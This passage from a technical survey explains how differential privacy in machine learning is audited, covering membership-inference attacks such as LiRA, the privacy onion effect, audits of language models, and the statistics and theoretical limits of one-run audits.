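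Access to the training process can also replace repeated retraining. A 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues needs only two training runs and gives precise estimates on datasets not designed for auditing, according to *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025). Their auditor sees the intermediate models, so every step supplies another noisy observation of the canary. An auditor who sees only the final model has much less information. For that case, Pradhan and colleagues use a canary that puts its whole gradient on the parameter that otherwise moves least during training, and they measure how far that parameter has moved at the end.

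Pradhan and colleagues also audited the replacement of one record with another. A replacement is one removal plus one addition, so a guarantee of ε for membership implies only 2ε for a replacement, with a larger δ. Their lower bounds exceeded the ε stated for membership but stayed within the bound for replacements. Someone whose participation is already public, and who wants to hide only their record's label, may therefore have less protection than the usual ε suggests.

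### Ordinary records and the likelihood-ratio attack

A canary audit doesn't measure how much a typical record leaks. Many attacks on ordinary records have used the same loss threshold for every record, on the assumption that a model fits its training data better than other data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) reports that such an attack on a CIFAR-10 model trained without DP was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be surest of membership. Some photographs are so easy that any model fits them well, whether or not they were in its training data.

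The likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues, LiRA, builds a separate test for each record. The attacker trains shadow models on random halves of the data, so that each record is in the training set of half the models. Carlini and colleagues used 256 models for most datasets and 64 for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. For each record, the attacker converts every model's confidence p in the correct label to log(p/(1 − p)), which is roughly Gaussian. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the values from models trained with the record and another to the values from models trained without it. The membership score is the ratio of the first density to the second at the target model's value.

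The results on CIFAR-10 show how little an average success rate says about the most exposed records:

| Attack | Average accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

LiRA is only 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the simple threshold attack, but it finds one member in twelve at a false positive rate where the simple attack finds none. At the same rate, LiRA finds 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and 1.4% on WikiText-103, a text dataset.

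The choice of measure matters just as much when an auditor converts these results to ε. LiRA's accuracy of 63.8% implies an ε of at least 0.57. For the same attack on the same kind of model, the error rates at 0.1% FPR imply at least 4.4, and those at 0.001% FPR imply at least 7.7, if the measured rates are exact. Accuracy gives the lowest figure because it averages over all records, as in the earlier example of 1,000 membership bits.

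The attack in the middle row, by Long and colleagues, is an early example of abstention. In the version that Carlini and colleagues tested, the attacker picks the 10% of records furthest from their nearest neighbour and makes no confident guesses about the rest. Its average accuracy is therefore poor, but at 0.1% FPR it has a higher true-positive rate than the loss-threshold attack, which is more accurate on average.

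Unusual records tend to be the most exposed. To test this, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 records from outside the dataset to CIFAR-10 and measured the distance between the two Gaussians for each record. The distances were close to zero for ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, somewhat larger for correctly labelled photographs from another source, and largest for CIFAR-10 test photographs with random labels.

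A statistic for the whole model cannot identify these records. Carlini and colleagues found that models with the same gap between training and test accuracy can differ in vulnerability by a factor of 100. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the ratio of test loss to training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. Developers can use this ratio as a warning about a model that takes little compute to obtain, but they need per-record scores to find out who is at risk.

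### Removing the most exposed records

One could try to reduce leakage by using per-record scores to find the most exposed records, deleting them and training again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs and ranked each photograph by how often LiRA guessed its membership correctly. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed photographs, many of them atypical or mislabelled, and repeated the experiment on the remaining 45,000.

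At an FPR of 0.01%, the attack on the original models had a TPR of 1.5% over all records, but only 0.1% over the 45,000 that would remain. After the deletion and retraining, the TPR on these 45,000 rose to 0.6%. Records that had been safe were now exposed, which the researchers compare to removing one layer of an onion and uncovering the next.

They ruled out several simpler explanations. Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave almost identical scores, with a correlation of 0.9998, so noise in the ranking was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random photographs left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller dataset was not the cause either. The remaining records stayed just as exposed when the researchers replaced the removed ones with 5,000 randomly labelled photographs from CIFAR-100, so the cause was not freed-up capacity to memorise other records.

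Most of the protection came from a few similar records. The researchers measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the accuracy, minus one, on ten photographs whose exposure had risen sharply. Deleting all 5,000 top-ranked records had raised the average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80. Deleting only the 25 most influential records for each photograph produced more than half of that increase. The same procedure raised the advantage on ten initially safe photographs from 0.02 to 0.14.

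A record's exposure therefore depends on the rest of the dataset, which is why per-instance DP is defined for a fixed record and a fixed dataset. Carlini and colleagues point out that the most exposed people have the most reason to ask for deletion, and that deleting their records can expose others. An attacker could also choose which records to have deleted to expose a particular person. Standard DP bounds still hold after such deletions, which is a practical reason to take the supremum over all datasets.

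### Language models and unstable decisions

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models, so most researchers had used weaker attacks or studied very small models. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to about a billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text. Most of their attacks used 128 reference models, their term for shadow models.

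The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. For models that saw each text once, with the amount of data matched to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The AUC for the billion-parameter model was only 0.553, so larger models were not always easier to attack. Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

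Hayes and colleagues then tested whether an attacker would reach the same verdict about a record if the developer trained the model again. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random seed that sets the batch order, and attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC varied little, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but the verdicts on many individual records changed. At an FPR of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, so the attacker called each of these records a member in roughly 41% to 59% of the copies. With a looser cutoff of about 28% to 72%, the share was 39.8%.

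The order of the training texts may explain part of this, because texts used late in training tend to be easier to detect, and a new seed changes when each text is used. Longer texts also tend to be more exposed. The texts most vulnerable to LiRA were not especially easy to extract from the model, so a test for verbatim memorisation, like the one on VaultGemma, cannot replace a membership test.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that a correct verdict on an unstable record does not reflect reliable inference. This is a fair warning about single verdicts, but an unstable record is not necessarily safe. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, the attacker wrongly calls the average non-member a member 2% of the time. If the attacker calls an unstable member a member in half of all copies, that is 25 times as often. If the FPR for that particular record is also 2%, the verdict multiplies the odds of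 membership by 25, which implies an ε of at least 3.2. The record's true FPR may be higher, since the one unstable member that they plot has heavily overlapping score distributions. Hayes and colleagues could not measure it with their 127 copies, because all of them had the same training set and no record was both a member and a non-member.

### Differences between groups

Averaging over a group of records reduces the noise and can show whether some kinds of people face more risk. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, wanted to make such comparisons with a separate threshold for each record. Adding or removing one record at a time would need 240,000 models to test 600 records with 400 models each. Instead, they flipped a coin for each tested record, then trained one model on the records that came up heads and another on those that came up tails, along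 with any data not under test. Repeating this 200 times produces 400 models that can be used to test every record, because each record was included in training 200 of them and left out of the other 200.

On 600 digits from MNIST, the shortcut and the direct method gave average attack accuracies within one percentage point of each other. They often disagreed about individual records, but the differences did not vary significantly between groups, so Yang and colleagues rely on the group averages.

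The disparity is the difference in the attacker's average advantage between the most and least exposed groups. For a neural network on MNIST, where each digit is a group, the disparity was 4.9 percentage points with ordinary training and 3.5 with DP-SGD at ε = 10. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs, it fell from 1.75 points to 1.19. When the attacks used one threshold for everyone, or one per group, the measured gaps on MNIST were smaller, and DP-SGD appeared to leave them unchanged or widen them slightly.

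Groups that contributed more to the gradient were more exposed, which is consistent with the higher computed ε that Yu and colleagues found for some groups. Yang and colleagues therefore modified DP-SGD to clip the gradients of such groups more tightly. This reduced the MNIST disparity further, to 2.9 points, but lowered model accuracy by about two points.

These gaps may be overstated because the method chooses each record's threshold from its scores across all the runs. If the success rate is also measured on those runs, even a record that leaks nothing would show an advantage of about 6 points at its best threshold by chance. This would inflate the advantage in every group, so it would affect the comparison between groups less than the comparison with the simpler attacks.

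### How much 400 models can show about one record

The number of models limits the ε that an audit can report for a single record. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 200 models trained with the record and 200 trained without it. At 95% confidence, the FPR could still be as high as 1.8% and the TPR as low as 98.2%, so the lower bound on ε is 4.0, even if the true value is infinite. The bound is 1.6 with 20 models on each side and 4.9 with 500.

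Weak leakage is even harder to measure. If the attacker guesses "member" for 55% of the 200 models with the record and 45% of those without it, the plain estimate of ε is 0.20, but the lower bound is zero. The 95% confidence intervals also include rates of 62% and 38%, which would give an ε of 0.49. Testing many records and reporting the highest score biases the estimate upward. Among 10,000 records that leak nothing, with independent guesses on 400 models each, the highest attack accuracy would be about 60% by chance.

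This limit also applies to LiRA's results at an FPR of 0.001%, which pool guesses over tens of thousands of records. For a single record, 128 models trained without it are too few to measure so low an error rate, and the Gaussian fit assumes the shape of the tails. LiRA's per-record scores are therefore more useful for ranking records than for assigning each one an ε.

Training more models would help, but it is practical only when each model takes little compute. The onion experiment could use 200,000 models because each took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 1,000 processor-hours in total. No developer could train a large language model even a few hundred times for an audit. Using the same models to test many records, as LiRA does, reduces the compute needed, but each record's score is then an average over random subsets of the data. The onion effect shows that the record's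 exposure in the full dataset may differ from that average. One-run audits train a single model with many randomised records, which loses most of the information about any one of them.

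## Experiments that randomise many records in one training run

An auditor who retrains a model many times gets many independent tests of one record. Steinke and colleagues instead get many tests from one model, by tossing a separate coin for each of many records to decide whether to include it in training. Other researchers had already attacked many records in the same model to save compute, but they had to assume that their guesses about which records were included were independent. That is doubtful, because every guess depends on the same trained parameters. Steinke and colleagues proved that testing many records in one model is valid without this assumption.

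### One model and many coins

The procedure has five steps.

1. The auditor picks m audit records, which can be ordinary data or canaries, and tosses a fair coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. Any other records always go in, so that the model still learns something useful.
2. The developer trains one model.
3. The auditor gives each audit record a score, which should be higher for members. An auditor who sees only the final model can use the amount by which the record's loss fell during training. One who sees every step can compare each update with the record's clipped gradient and add up how far the model moved in the direction that the record would have pushed it.
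4. The auditor guesses "member" for the records with the highest scores and "non-member" for those with the lowest, and abstains on the rest. This makes r guesses in total.
5. The auditor checks the guesses against the coins and counts the correct ones.

The coin flips make the audit valid because they fix every record's propensity score at one half. Cebere and colleagues call this random assignment the key statistical assumption behind such audits.

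### Why dependent guesses do no harm

Steinke and colleagues consider one coin flip at a time, comparing training sets that differ in a single audit record. Comparing sets that differ in all m audit records would be simpler, but the DP guarantee would then be only mε, which is useless with thousands of records.

We start with δ = 0 and fix the model that the auditor saw, which also fixes all the guesses. The first record's coin was fair, so the guess about it is right with probability at most q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε), the usual cap under ε-DP. The second record's coin was fair even given the first result, so the same cap applies after the first coin is revealed. The same holds for every later record, whatever the earlier coins showed. Dependence between the guesses therefore cannot raise the probability that any of them is right above q.

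By induction, Binomial(r, q) stochastically dominates the number of correct guesses W, so for any v, W is no more likely than a binomial count to be at least v. Under randomised response, W follows this binomial distribution exactly, so the bound is tight for δ = 0.

If δ is positive, the algorithm may occasionally give a coin away completely. Let B(v) be the probability that Binomial(r, q) reaches v. The theorem then becomes

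Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ B(v) + 2mδ · max over i of (B(v − i) − B(v)) / i,

where i runs from 1 to m. The expected number of coins given away is at most 2mδ. The last term covers the worst way to spread them over possible runs, which is to give away none in most runs and, in a few, just enough to lift the count from v − i to v.

To get a lower bound at 95% confidence, the auditor sets v to the observed number of correct guesses and raises ε from 0 until the right-hand side reaches 5%.

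### The trade-off in abstention

A perfect score shows how much the number of guesses matters. If all r guesses are correct and δ = 0, the right-hand side is q^r. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest ε that the audit can certify:

| Guesses, all correct | Largest certifiable ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.81 |

Four correct guesses out of four do not prove leakage, because random guessing would produce them 6% of the time. An auditor who abstains too often therefore has too little evidence, but one who guesses about every record includes many guesses that are little better than chance.

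Steinke and colleagues illustrate this with Gaussian noise. An algorithm assigns +1 or −1 to each of 100,000 coins, adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each value, and publishes the results. This satisfies 1-GDP, and its exact ε is 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. An auditor who guesses every coin is right about 69% of the time, which gives a lower bound on ε of only about 0.8. The bound is highest, at 2.675, when the auditor guesses only the coins with the most extreme values, about 1,510 of them, and gets 1,439 right. With only ten guesses, even a perfect score would give no lower bound, because the δ term alone would exceed 5%.

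Most of the gap between 2.675 and 4.38 comes from averaging. The plain estimate from 1,439 right and 71 wrong guesses is log(1,439/71), or 3.01. The ε of 4.38 reflects still rarer and more revealing outputs. Allowing for chance lowers 3.01 to about 2.8, and the δ term lowers it further to 2.675.

The δ term is this large because the theorem has to cover algorithms unlike any that people use. Steinke and colleagues construct one that behaves normally in 95% of runs and reveals extra coins in the other 5%. With the numbers above, it could reveal an extra 1.3% of the guessed coins outright in those runs and still satisfy (ε, δ)-DP. Gaussian noise does not behave like this, but the researchers see no obvious general way to exclude algorithms that do.

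Randomised response has no such gap. All its answers are equally reliable, so abstaining doesn't help. With 10,000 guesses at the accuracy expected for ε = 4, the lower bound is 3.87. For most other algorithms, Keinan and colleagues distinguish between whether a bound is valid and whether it is tight. An audit with enough separate runs can approach the true ε on a suitable pair of datasets, but one-run audits of some algorithms seem to stay below it.

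Abstention in the Gaussian example does not pick out more exposed records, because all of them have the same protection. It keeps the outputs in which the noise happened to hide the coin least.

### The first results and the choice of r

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on a WideResNet, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD. They added 5,000 canaries and let the auditor see every training step. Each canary had an artificial gradient that was nonzero at only one randomly chosen parameter. No two canaries shared a parameter, so they barely interfered with one another. For proved upper bounds on ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%.

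These bounds are looser than those from repeated training, but they required only one ordinary training run. An audit that gives a lower bound of 1.8 when the proved upper bound on ε is 4 could detect a serious coding error, such as noise far below the intended level, but not an error that raised the true ε from 4 to 5.

The audit is weaker when the auditor can insert only real images and sees only the final model. Steinke and colleagues used unseen CIFAR-10 test photographs, some with deliberately wrong labels. Adding audit records strengthened the audit up to a point and then weakened it, perhaps because the model could not memorise them all. Extra training data outside the audit also weakened it considerably. Neither problem appeared when the auditor controlled gradients and saw every step.

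The reported bounds also depend on how Steinke and colleagues chose the number of guesses. They tried several combinations of "member" and "non-member" guesses on the same data and reported only the highest bound. This is multiple testing and needs a correction, because the best of several noisy results tends to be too high. They acknowledge that selecting the bound this way reduces the confidence below 95%.

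An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing r from the scores alone, before looking at the coins. For δ = 0 this does not weaken the bound, because the theorem holds for any fixed model output. A variant with a slightly different error term covers δ > 0. Steinke and colleagues also suggest choosing r on one set of observations and auditing on another. A cruder correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of settings tried. With 20 settings, a score of 600 out of 1,000 would then give a bound of about 0.22 instead of 0.30.

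### Testing a whole trade-off curve

The binomial theorem describes an algorithm by a single pair (ε, δ). For Gaussian noise, that pair matches the true trade-off curve between false positives and false negatives at only one point on each side and is too pessimistic everywhere else. *Auditing f-Differential Privacy in One Run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses the whole curve. It tests the null hypothesis that the algorithm satisfies f-DP for a particular f, such as the μ-GDP curve.

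Let p_i be the probability that exactly i of the r guesses are right, and pick one of the m audit records at random. The probability that the auditor guesses this record correctly and has i correct guesses in total is (i/m) · p_i. Now suppose the record's coin had landed the other way, but training had produced the same model and the other coins were unchanged. The guess would be wrong and the total would be i − 1. Outcomes of this kind have probability ((r − i + 1)/m) · p_{i−1}. Only the membership of one record separates the two cases, so f-DP limits how much likelier one can be than the other:

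(i/m) · p_i ≤ 1 − f( ((r − i + 1)/m) · p_{i−1} ).

The same inequality holds when both sides add up the probabilities over any set of counts i. This matters because a single p_i may be tiny. Under ε-DP, 1 − f(x) is at most e^ε · x, so the inequality implies

p_i / p_{i−1} ≤ e^ε · (r − i + 1) / i.

This limit equals the ratio between neighbouring probabilities in Binomial(r, q). So the recursion reproduces the earlier theorem for δ = 0 and extends it to other curves without a separate mδ term.

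To test a curve after v correct guesses, the auditor assumes that the probability of at least v correct guesses is 5%. The recursion then sets a minimum for the probability of v − 1 or more, then of v − 2 or more, and so on down to zero or more. If that last minimum exceeds 1, the assumption is impossible and the true probability must be below 5%. The auditor then rejects the curve and tries a weaker one. The result is the strongest privacy curve that the test does not reject.

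Mahloujifar and colleagues simulated an ideal attacker on Gaussian noise, with 100,000 canaries for most settings and a million for the smallest ε. At δ = 10⁻⁵ the results were:

| True ε | Lower bound from the binomial theorem | Estimate from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 1.99 | 1.33 | 1.59 |
| 4.37 | 2.61 | 3.61 |
| 9.99 | 4.99 | 8.16 |

The row for 4.37 is essentially the Gaussian example above. Applying the older theorem at 60 values of δ along the curve only raised its result from 2.61 to 2.71. The older bound also gets worse once the number of canaries is large, because mδ grows with that number, while the new bound keeps improving. Mahloujifar and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to simplifications in the numerical procedure.

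The audit can also use guesses with more than two possible answers. The auditor can prepare k candidate canaries for each place in the training set, insert one at random, and later guess which one was inserted. A random guess has only a 1/k chance of being correct, so each correct guess is stronger evidence and the audit needs fewer canaries.

The higher numbers depend on the assumption that the algorithm's own curve is roughly Gaussian. Rejecting μ-GDP proves that an attacker can beat the Gaussian curve somewhere, but not at which error rates. The reported ε is calculated from the Gaussian curve that was not rejected, at δ = 10⁻⁵, so it is a true lower bound only if the assumption holds. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore call their result an estimate. A developer who only wants to test code against its own proved curve does not need this assumption, because any rejection of that curve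 points to an error.

### How accurate the selected guesses should be

The binomial theorem allows every guess to be as accurate as ε permits. With Gaussian noise, only a few outputs are that revealing, and the hypothesis predicts how accurate the most confident guesses should be. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on this prediction. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), obtained tight results only for independent guesses. Abstention makes guesses dependent, because whether the auditor keeps one depends on the scores of the others.

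Xiang and colleagues compare the real audit with an idealised one in which each coin passes through its own independent noisy channel with trade-off curve f. If an output has privacy loss L, the best guess about its coin is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|L|). The auditor keeps the r outputs with the largest |L|. Let w be the share of all possible outputs that rank below the best discarded one, and let γ(w) be the average error rate of the outputs that rank above it. Given w, the number of errors follows Binomial(r, γ(w)). Averaging over w gives the probability of seeing so few errors if the hypothesis is true.

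In the Gaussian example, 1-GDP predicts that about 95.3% of the 1,510 most confident guesses will be correct, which matches what the auditor observed. A noticeably smaller μ predicts more errors. By this calculation, the 1,439 correct guesses rule out every μ up to about 0.945, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.1. The binomial theorem gives 2.675 from the same guesses. Guessing on all 100,000 coins would give an ε of about 4.3, even though only 69% of the guesses would be correct.

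The trade-off in abstention therefore disappears in this idealised case. Xiang and colleagues found the same in a simulation of 0.8-GDP, where their bound kept rising with the number of guesses while the binomial bound rose and then fell. In practice, they still advise abstaining when a guess would be close to random.

The gains in actual training are also large. Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet, another image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 one-parameter canaries, and applied both methods to the same 500 guesses. The averages over five runs were:

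| Proved ε | Binomial theorem | Independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 2.19 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 4.56 |

For ε = 2, the average of five audits exceeds the proved bound. A valid audit at 95% confidence should rarely give a value above the true one, so either the training code leaked more than it should have or the audit overstated the leakage.

The audit is open to doubt because its theorem assumes that learning which other guesses are right never makes a guess more accurate than the best guess through a single channel. Xiang and colleagues give a counterexample, an algorithm that publishes all the coins with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. A few correct guesses are evidence that the algorithm has published everything, and hence that all the other guesses are right too. Xiang and colleagues consider such algorithms too contrived to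 matter in practice.

The proof also has a gap when the auditor abstains. It replaces each released guess with one from an independent channel and assumes the replacement is at least as accurate. This is reasonable for an average guess, but the auditor releases its most confident guesses, which can be more accurate than their replacements. The theorem may still hold for ordinary noisy training. For now, the binomial theorem has the firmer proof, although its bounds are weaker.

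### Canaries designed for a single run

Better statistics cannot make up for a weak attack. *UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) reports that earlier one-run audits with access only to the final model's outputs reached an ε of about 1.3 when the proved ε was 4, using 1,000 audit records. Liu and Xiong attribute much of this gap to the audit records. Training on one photograph of a cat also lowers the loss on other cat photographs, including those left out of training, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. Ranking records by loss also mistakes easy records for members, because both have low loss. LiRA solves that problem with shadow models, but training them would require the extra runs that a one-run audit is meant to avoid.

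UniAud uses unrelated canaries, each pairing a random noise input with a random label. A model cannot learn any general rule from such data, so it can predict a canary's label only by memorising it. With ten classes, the loss is about log 10, or 2.3, on an unseen canary and close to zero on a memorised one.

The developer trains on all the canaries, and the auditor then draws a second random label for each. A coin toss decides which of the two labels to present, and the auditor guesses whether it is the one used in training. The score also changes and is now the difference between the model's losses on the two labels. Because both losses are for the same input, its difficulty largely cancels out. Tossing the coin after training is valid because both labels come from the same distribution, so nobody could tell without the model which one the developer had used.

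Liu and Xiong report that UniAud matches the best audits of final models that rely on thousands of training runs. Comparing its results with a proved ε needs care because Liu and Xiong define DP for datasets that differ in one entry, whereas the usual accounting for DP-SGD covers adding or removing a record. Swapping one label for another replaces a record, so an ε for addition or removal allows up to 2ε here, as in the replacement audits described earlier. A result slightly above the usual ε would therefore not prove that the code is faulty.

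The basic version of UniAud trains a small two-layer network on only noise. This audit can show whether the training code clips gradients and adds noise correctly, but the network has no other use and the audit involves no real person's record. For models that people will use, Liu and Xiong propose UniAud++, which attaches an artificial trigger to some real records and trains a separate output layer to recall a random tag for each. The separate layer keeps the audit from competing directly with the model's main task and reduces its accuracy only slightly. The resulting bound measures how well the model memorised the tags, which may differ greatly from how much it reveals about the records that carry them.

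## Proofs of what a one-run audit can miss

A one-run audit can produce a bound far below the true ε even with the best possible audit records and guesses. Keinan and colleagues prove this and show what causes the gap. They set δ to zero to simplify the analysis and assume the auditor knows the algorithm completely. In their version of the audit, each place in the dataset has two candidate records, and a fair coin decides which one goes in.

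The proofs use expected accuracy to measure an audit. This is the average share of guesses that are right, and it has the usual cap of e^ε/(1 + e^ε). One-run auditing is tight for an algorithm if, as the dataset grows, the auditor can make more and more guesses while the accuracy approaches the cap. The reported bound then approaches ε. One-run audits are tight for some algorithms and fail badly on others, whereas audits that rerun the algorithm many times are tight for every algorithm, because the auditor can attack the worst record repeatedly and guess only after the most revealing outputs.

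### Three algorithms that give no privacy

Keinan and colleagues illustrate the failures with three simple algorithms. None satisfies ε-DP for any finite ε, so a tight audit would be right almost every time.

Name and Shame publishes one record chosen at random, so the auditor learns that record's coin flip and nothing about the others. With k guesses, the best expected accuracy is therefore 1/2 + 1/(2k), or 50.5% for 100 guesses. An auditor who guessed only on the published record would always be right, but a single correct guess is too little evidence to establish a leak.

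The All or Nothing algorithm publishes the whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. An auditor's best expected accuracy is 1/2 + p/2. If p is 0.01, the auditor finds no leakage in 99 audits out of 100, on average, and total leakage in the other one. Any method that runs the algorithm only a few times has this problem.

XOR takes one bit from each person and publishes whether the number of ones is odd. Someone who knows every bit but one can work out the last, and DP is meant to protect against an attacker who knows that much. A one-run auditor has to guess bits set by fair coin flips without knowing the others, so the published result doesn't help it guess any single bit. With two or more records, each guess has exactly a 50% chance of being right, however often the auditor abstains.

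XOR is the most worrying of these cases. On n records, Name and Shame satisfies (0, 1/n)-DP and All or Nothing satisfies (0, p)-DP, so both count as private if δ is large enough. XOR reveals the last bit every time, so it fails DP for every δ below 1. Keinan and colleagues call this masking of one record by others "interference" and consider it the main barrier to one-run auditing.

### From the worst case to the average record

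The theory rests on a version of the privacy loss that takes the auditor's ignorance into account. For coin i and output o, the distributional privacy loss is

ℓ_i(o) = log( Pr[o | coin i is heads] / Pr[o | coin i is tails] ).

The ordinary privacy loss compares two fixed datasets. Here the probabilities also average over all the other coins, because the auditor doesn't know how they fell. After seeing o, the best possible guess about coin i is right with probability a(|ℓ_i(o)|), where a(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x).

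If the auditor must guess every coin, the best expected accuracy is the average of a(|ℓ_i(o)|) over all records and outputs. Keinan and colleagues place this average at the bottom of a chain of privacy notions:

average over records and outputs ≤ average over outputs, for the most exposed record ≤ worst record and worst output ≤ a(ε).

Only the last term, a(ε), also takes the worst case over the other records. The table gives each term's value for the three algorithms, with 1,000 records and p = 0.01.

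| Privacy notion, as accuracy of the best guess | Name and Shame | All or Nothing | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over everything (ε-DP) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other records random, worst output, worst record | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Other records random, average output, worst record | 100% | 50.5% | 50% |
| Other records random, average output, average record | 50.05% | 50.5% | 50% |

Guessing accuracy drops at a different step for each algorithm. For XOR, interference reduces it to chance as soon as the other records are random. For All or Nothing, it drops when the average includes outputs that reveal nothing, and for Name and Shame, it drops when the average includes records that leak nothing. For real algorithms, some accuracy can be lost at every step.

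The bottom row also equals one half plus half the total variation distance between the outputs for heads and for tails, averaged over the records. Dwork and colleagues rejected a small total variation distance as a privacy guarantee because it still allows a few people to be completely exposed. An audit that guesses every coin measures this kind of average, so it can miss such exposures.

### What abstention can recover

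If the auditor may abstain but must make at least k guesses, the best expected accuracy is the average of a(|ℓ_i(o)|) over the k records that the output exposes most. The rest of the chain stays the same. Abstaining therefore keeps unexposed records from lowering the average, provided that at least k records are well exposed.

Guessing on only a few records may help very little. In the earlier example of 1,000 published membership bits, ε is 4 for one record and 0.1 for the rest. Guessing on only the ε = 4 record and nine others raises the expected accuracy from 52.5% to 57.1%, but ten guesses at that accuracy are no evidence of leakage.

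Abstention works much better when many records have a chance of being exposed. Suppose an algorithm turns each coin into −1 or +1 and publishes it with Laplace noise. At ε = 4, an auditor who guesses every coin is right 93.2% of the time, which converts to an ε of only 2.6. But slightly more than half of the published values fall below −1 or above +1, where the privacy loss is exactly 4. An auditor who guesses only on those values is right 98.2% of the time, the most that ε = 4 allows.

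The same idea gives the general condition for tightness. For every ε′ below the true ε, the number of records whose distributional privacy loss reaches ε′ must grow without limit as the dataset grows, though their share of the dataset can shrink to zero. In the example of the published bits, adding a million more people at ε = 0.1 would not help the auditor find the one person at ε = 4.

Algorithms that apply the same randomised procedure to each record separately, as in the Laplace example, always meet this condition. If the auditor can't abstain, the condition is far stricter, because it must be possible to turn the output into something close to randomised response at the full ε for nearly every record.

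### Interference in sums and in DP-SGD

Model training combines records by adding up their gradients, so the simplest useful model of interference is a count. Suppose each of n people has a 0 or a 1, and an algorithm publishes the exact number of ones. Anyone who knows the other n − 1 values can work out the last, so ε is infinite. An auditor who knows none of the values can guess them with an expected accuracy of at most 1/2 + 1/(2√n). With 1,000 people, the best expected accuracy is about 51.3%. The auditor can't improve on this by abstaining from some guesses, because the count reveals the same amount about everyone.

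Separate counts for small groups are much easier to audit. With a million people in groups of ten, about 200 groups will consist entirely of ones or entirely of zeros, and their counts reveal some 2,000 coins with certainty. Keinan and colleagues prove that one-run auditing is tight if the group size grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. (They state this as an exact condition, which is slightly too strict. Groups of size ½ log₂ n also work, since about 2√n people would still be in uniform groups.)

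DP-SGD with one-parameter canaries behaves like a noisy version of these group counts, where all canaries that share a parameter form a group. Keinan and colleagues audited it with 1,000 parameters, 100 training steps, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each step used a random tenth of the records, and every record was a canary. The auditor saw every step and, as usual, guessed only on the canaries with the highest and lowest scores. The results are averages over 200 runs.

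With 5,000 canaries, the auditor's accuracy and the plain estimate of ε both fell as the auditor guessed on a larger share of the canaries. The 95% lower bound reflected the usual trade-off between accuracy and the number of guesses.

Another test varied the number of canaries per parameter while the auditor always made 100 guesses. Earlier audits had used at most one, which avoids interference. The mean lower bound rose from 0.49 with one canary per parameter to 0.62 with eight, roughly equivalent to going from 70 correct guesses to 73. With eight, the auditor needs only the 12 or 13 most extreme parameters to make 100 guesses, and these give the clearest evidence. The bound fell again with too many canaries per parameter, because each one contributed too little to the total.

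Even 0.62 is far below the proved ε of 2. The small number of guesses explains about a third of the gap, since 100 guesses at the maximum accuracy for ε = 2 would give a bound of about 1.5. These tests used the most favourable kind of access and no real data, so they illustrate the theory better than they predict practical audit results.

### Revealing the coins one at a time

If the auditor's ignorance of the other coins causes interference, one remedy is to reveal some of them. Keinan and colleagues propose an adaptive audit in which the auditor takes the records in any order and learns each coin after guessing or abstaining on it, so later guesses can use everything learned so far.

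The binomial bound still holds when the auditor knows the earlier coins, because its proof limits the accuracy of each guess given all of them.

Showing the auditor all the other coins before each guess would remove interference but invalidate the audit. Suppose an algorithm publishes the XOR of 1,000 bits by randomised response with ε = 0.1. For each bit, an auditor who knows the other 999 can combine them with the published bit to make a guess. If the published bit is correct, which happens 52.5% of the time, all 1,000 guesses are right. The binomial formula would then give a lower bound of 5.81 on ε, although its true value is 0.1.

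If an algorithm publishes the XOR of each pair of bits, an ordinary one-run auditor can guess the bits no better than chance, but an adaptive auditor can abstain on the first bit of each pair, learn its value, and then deduce the second without error.

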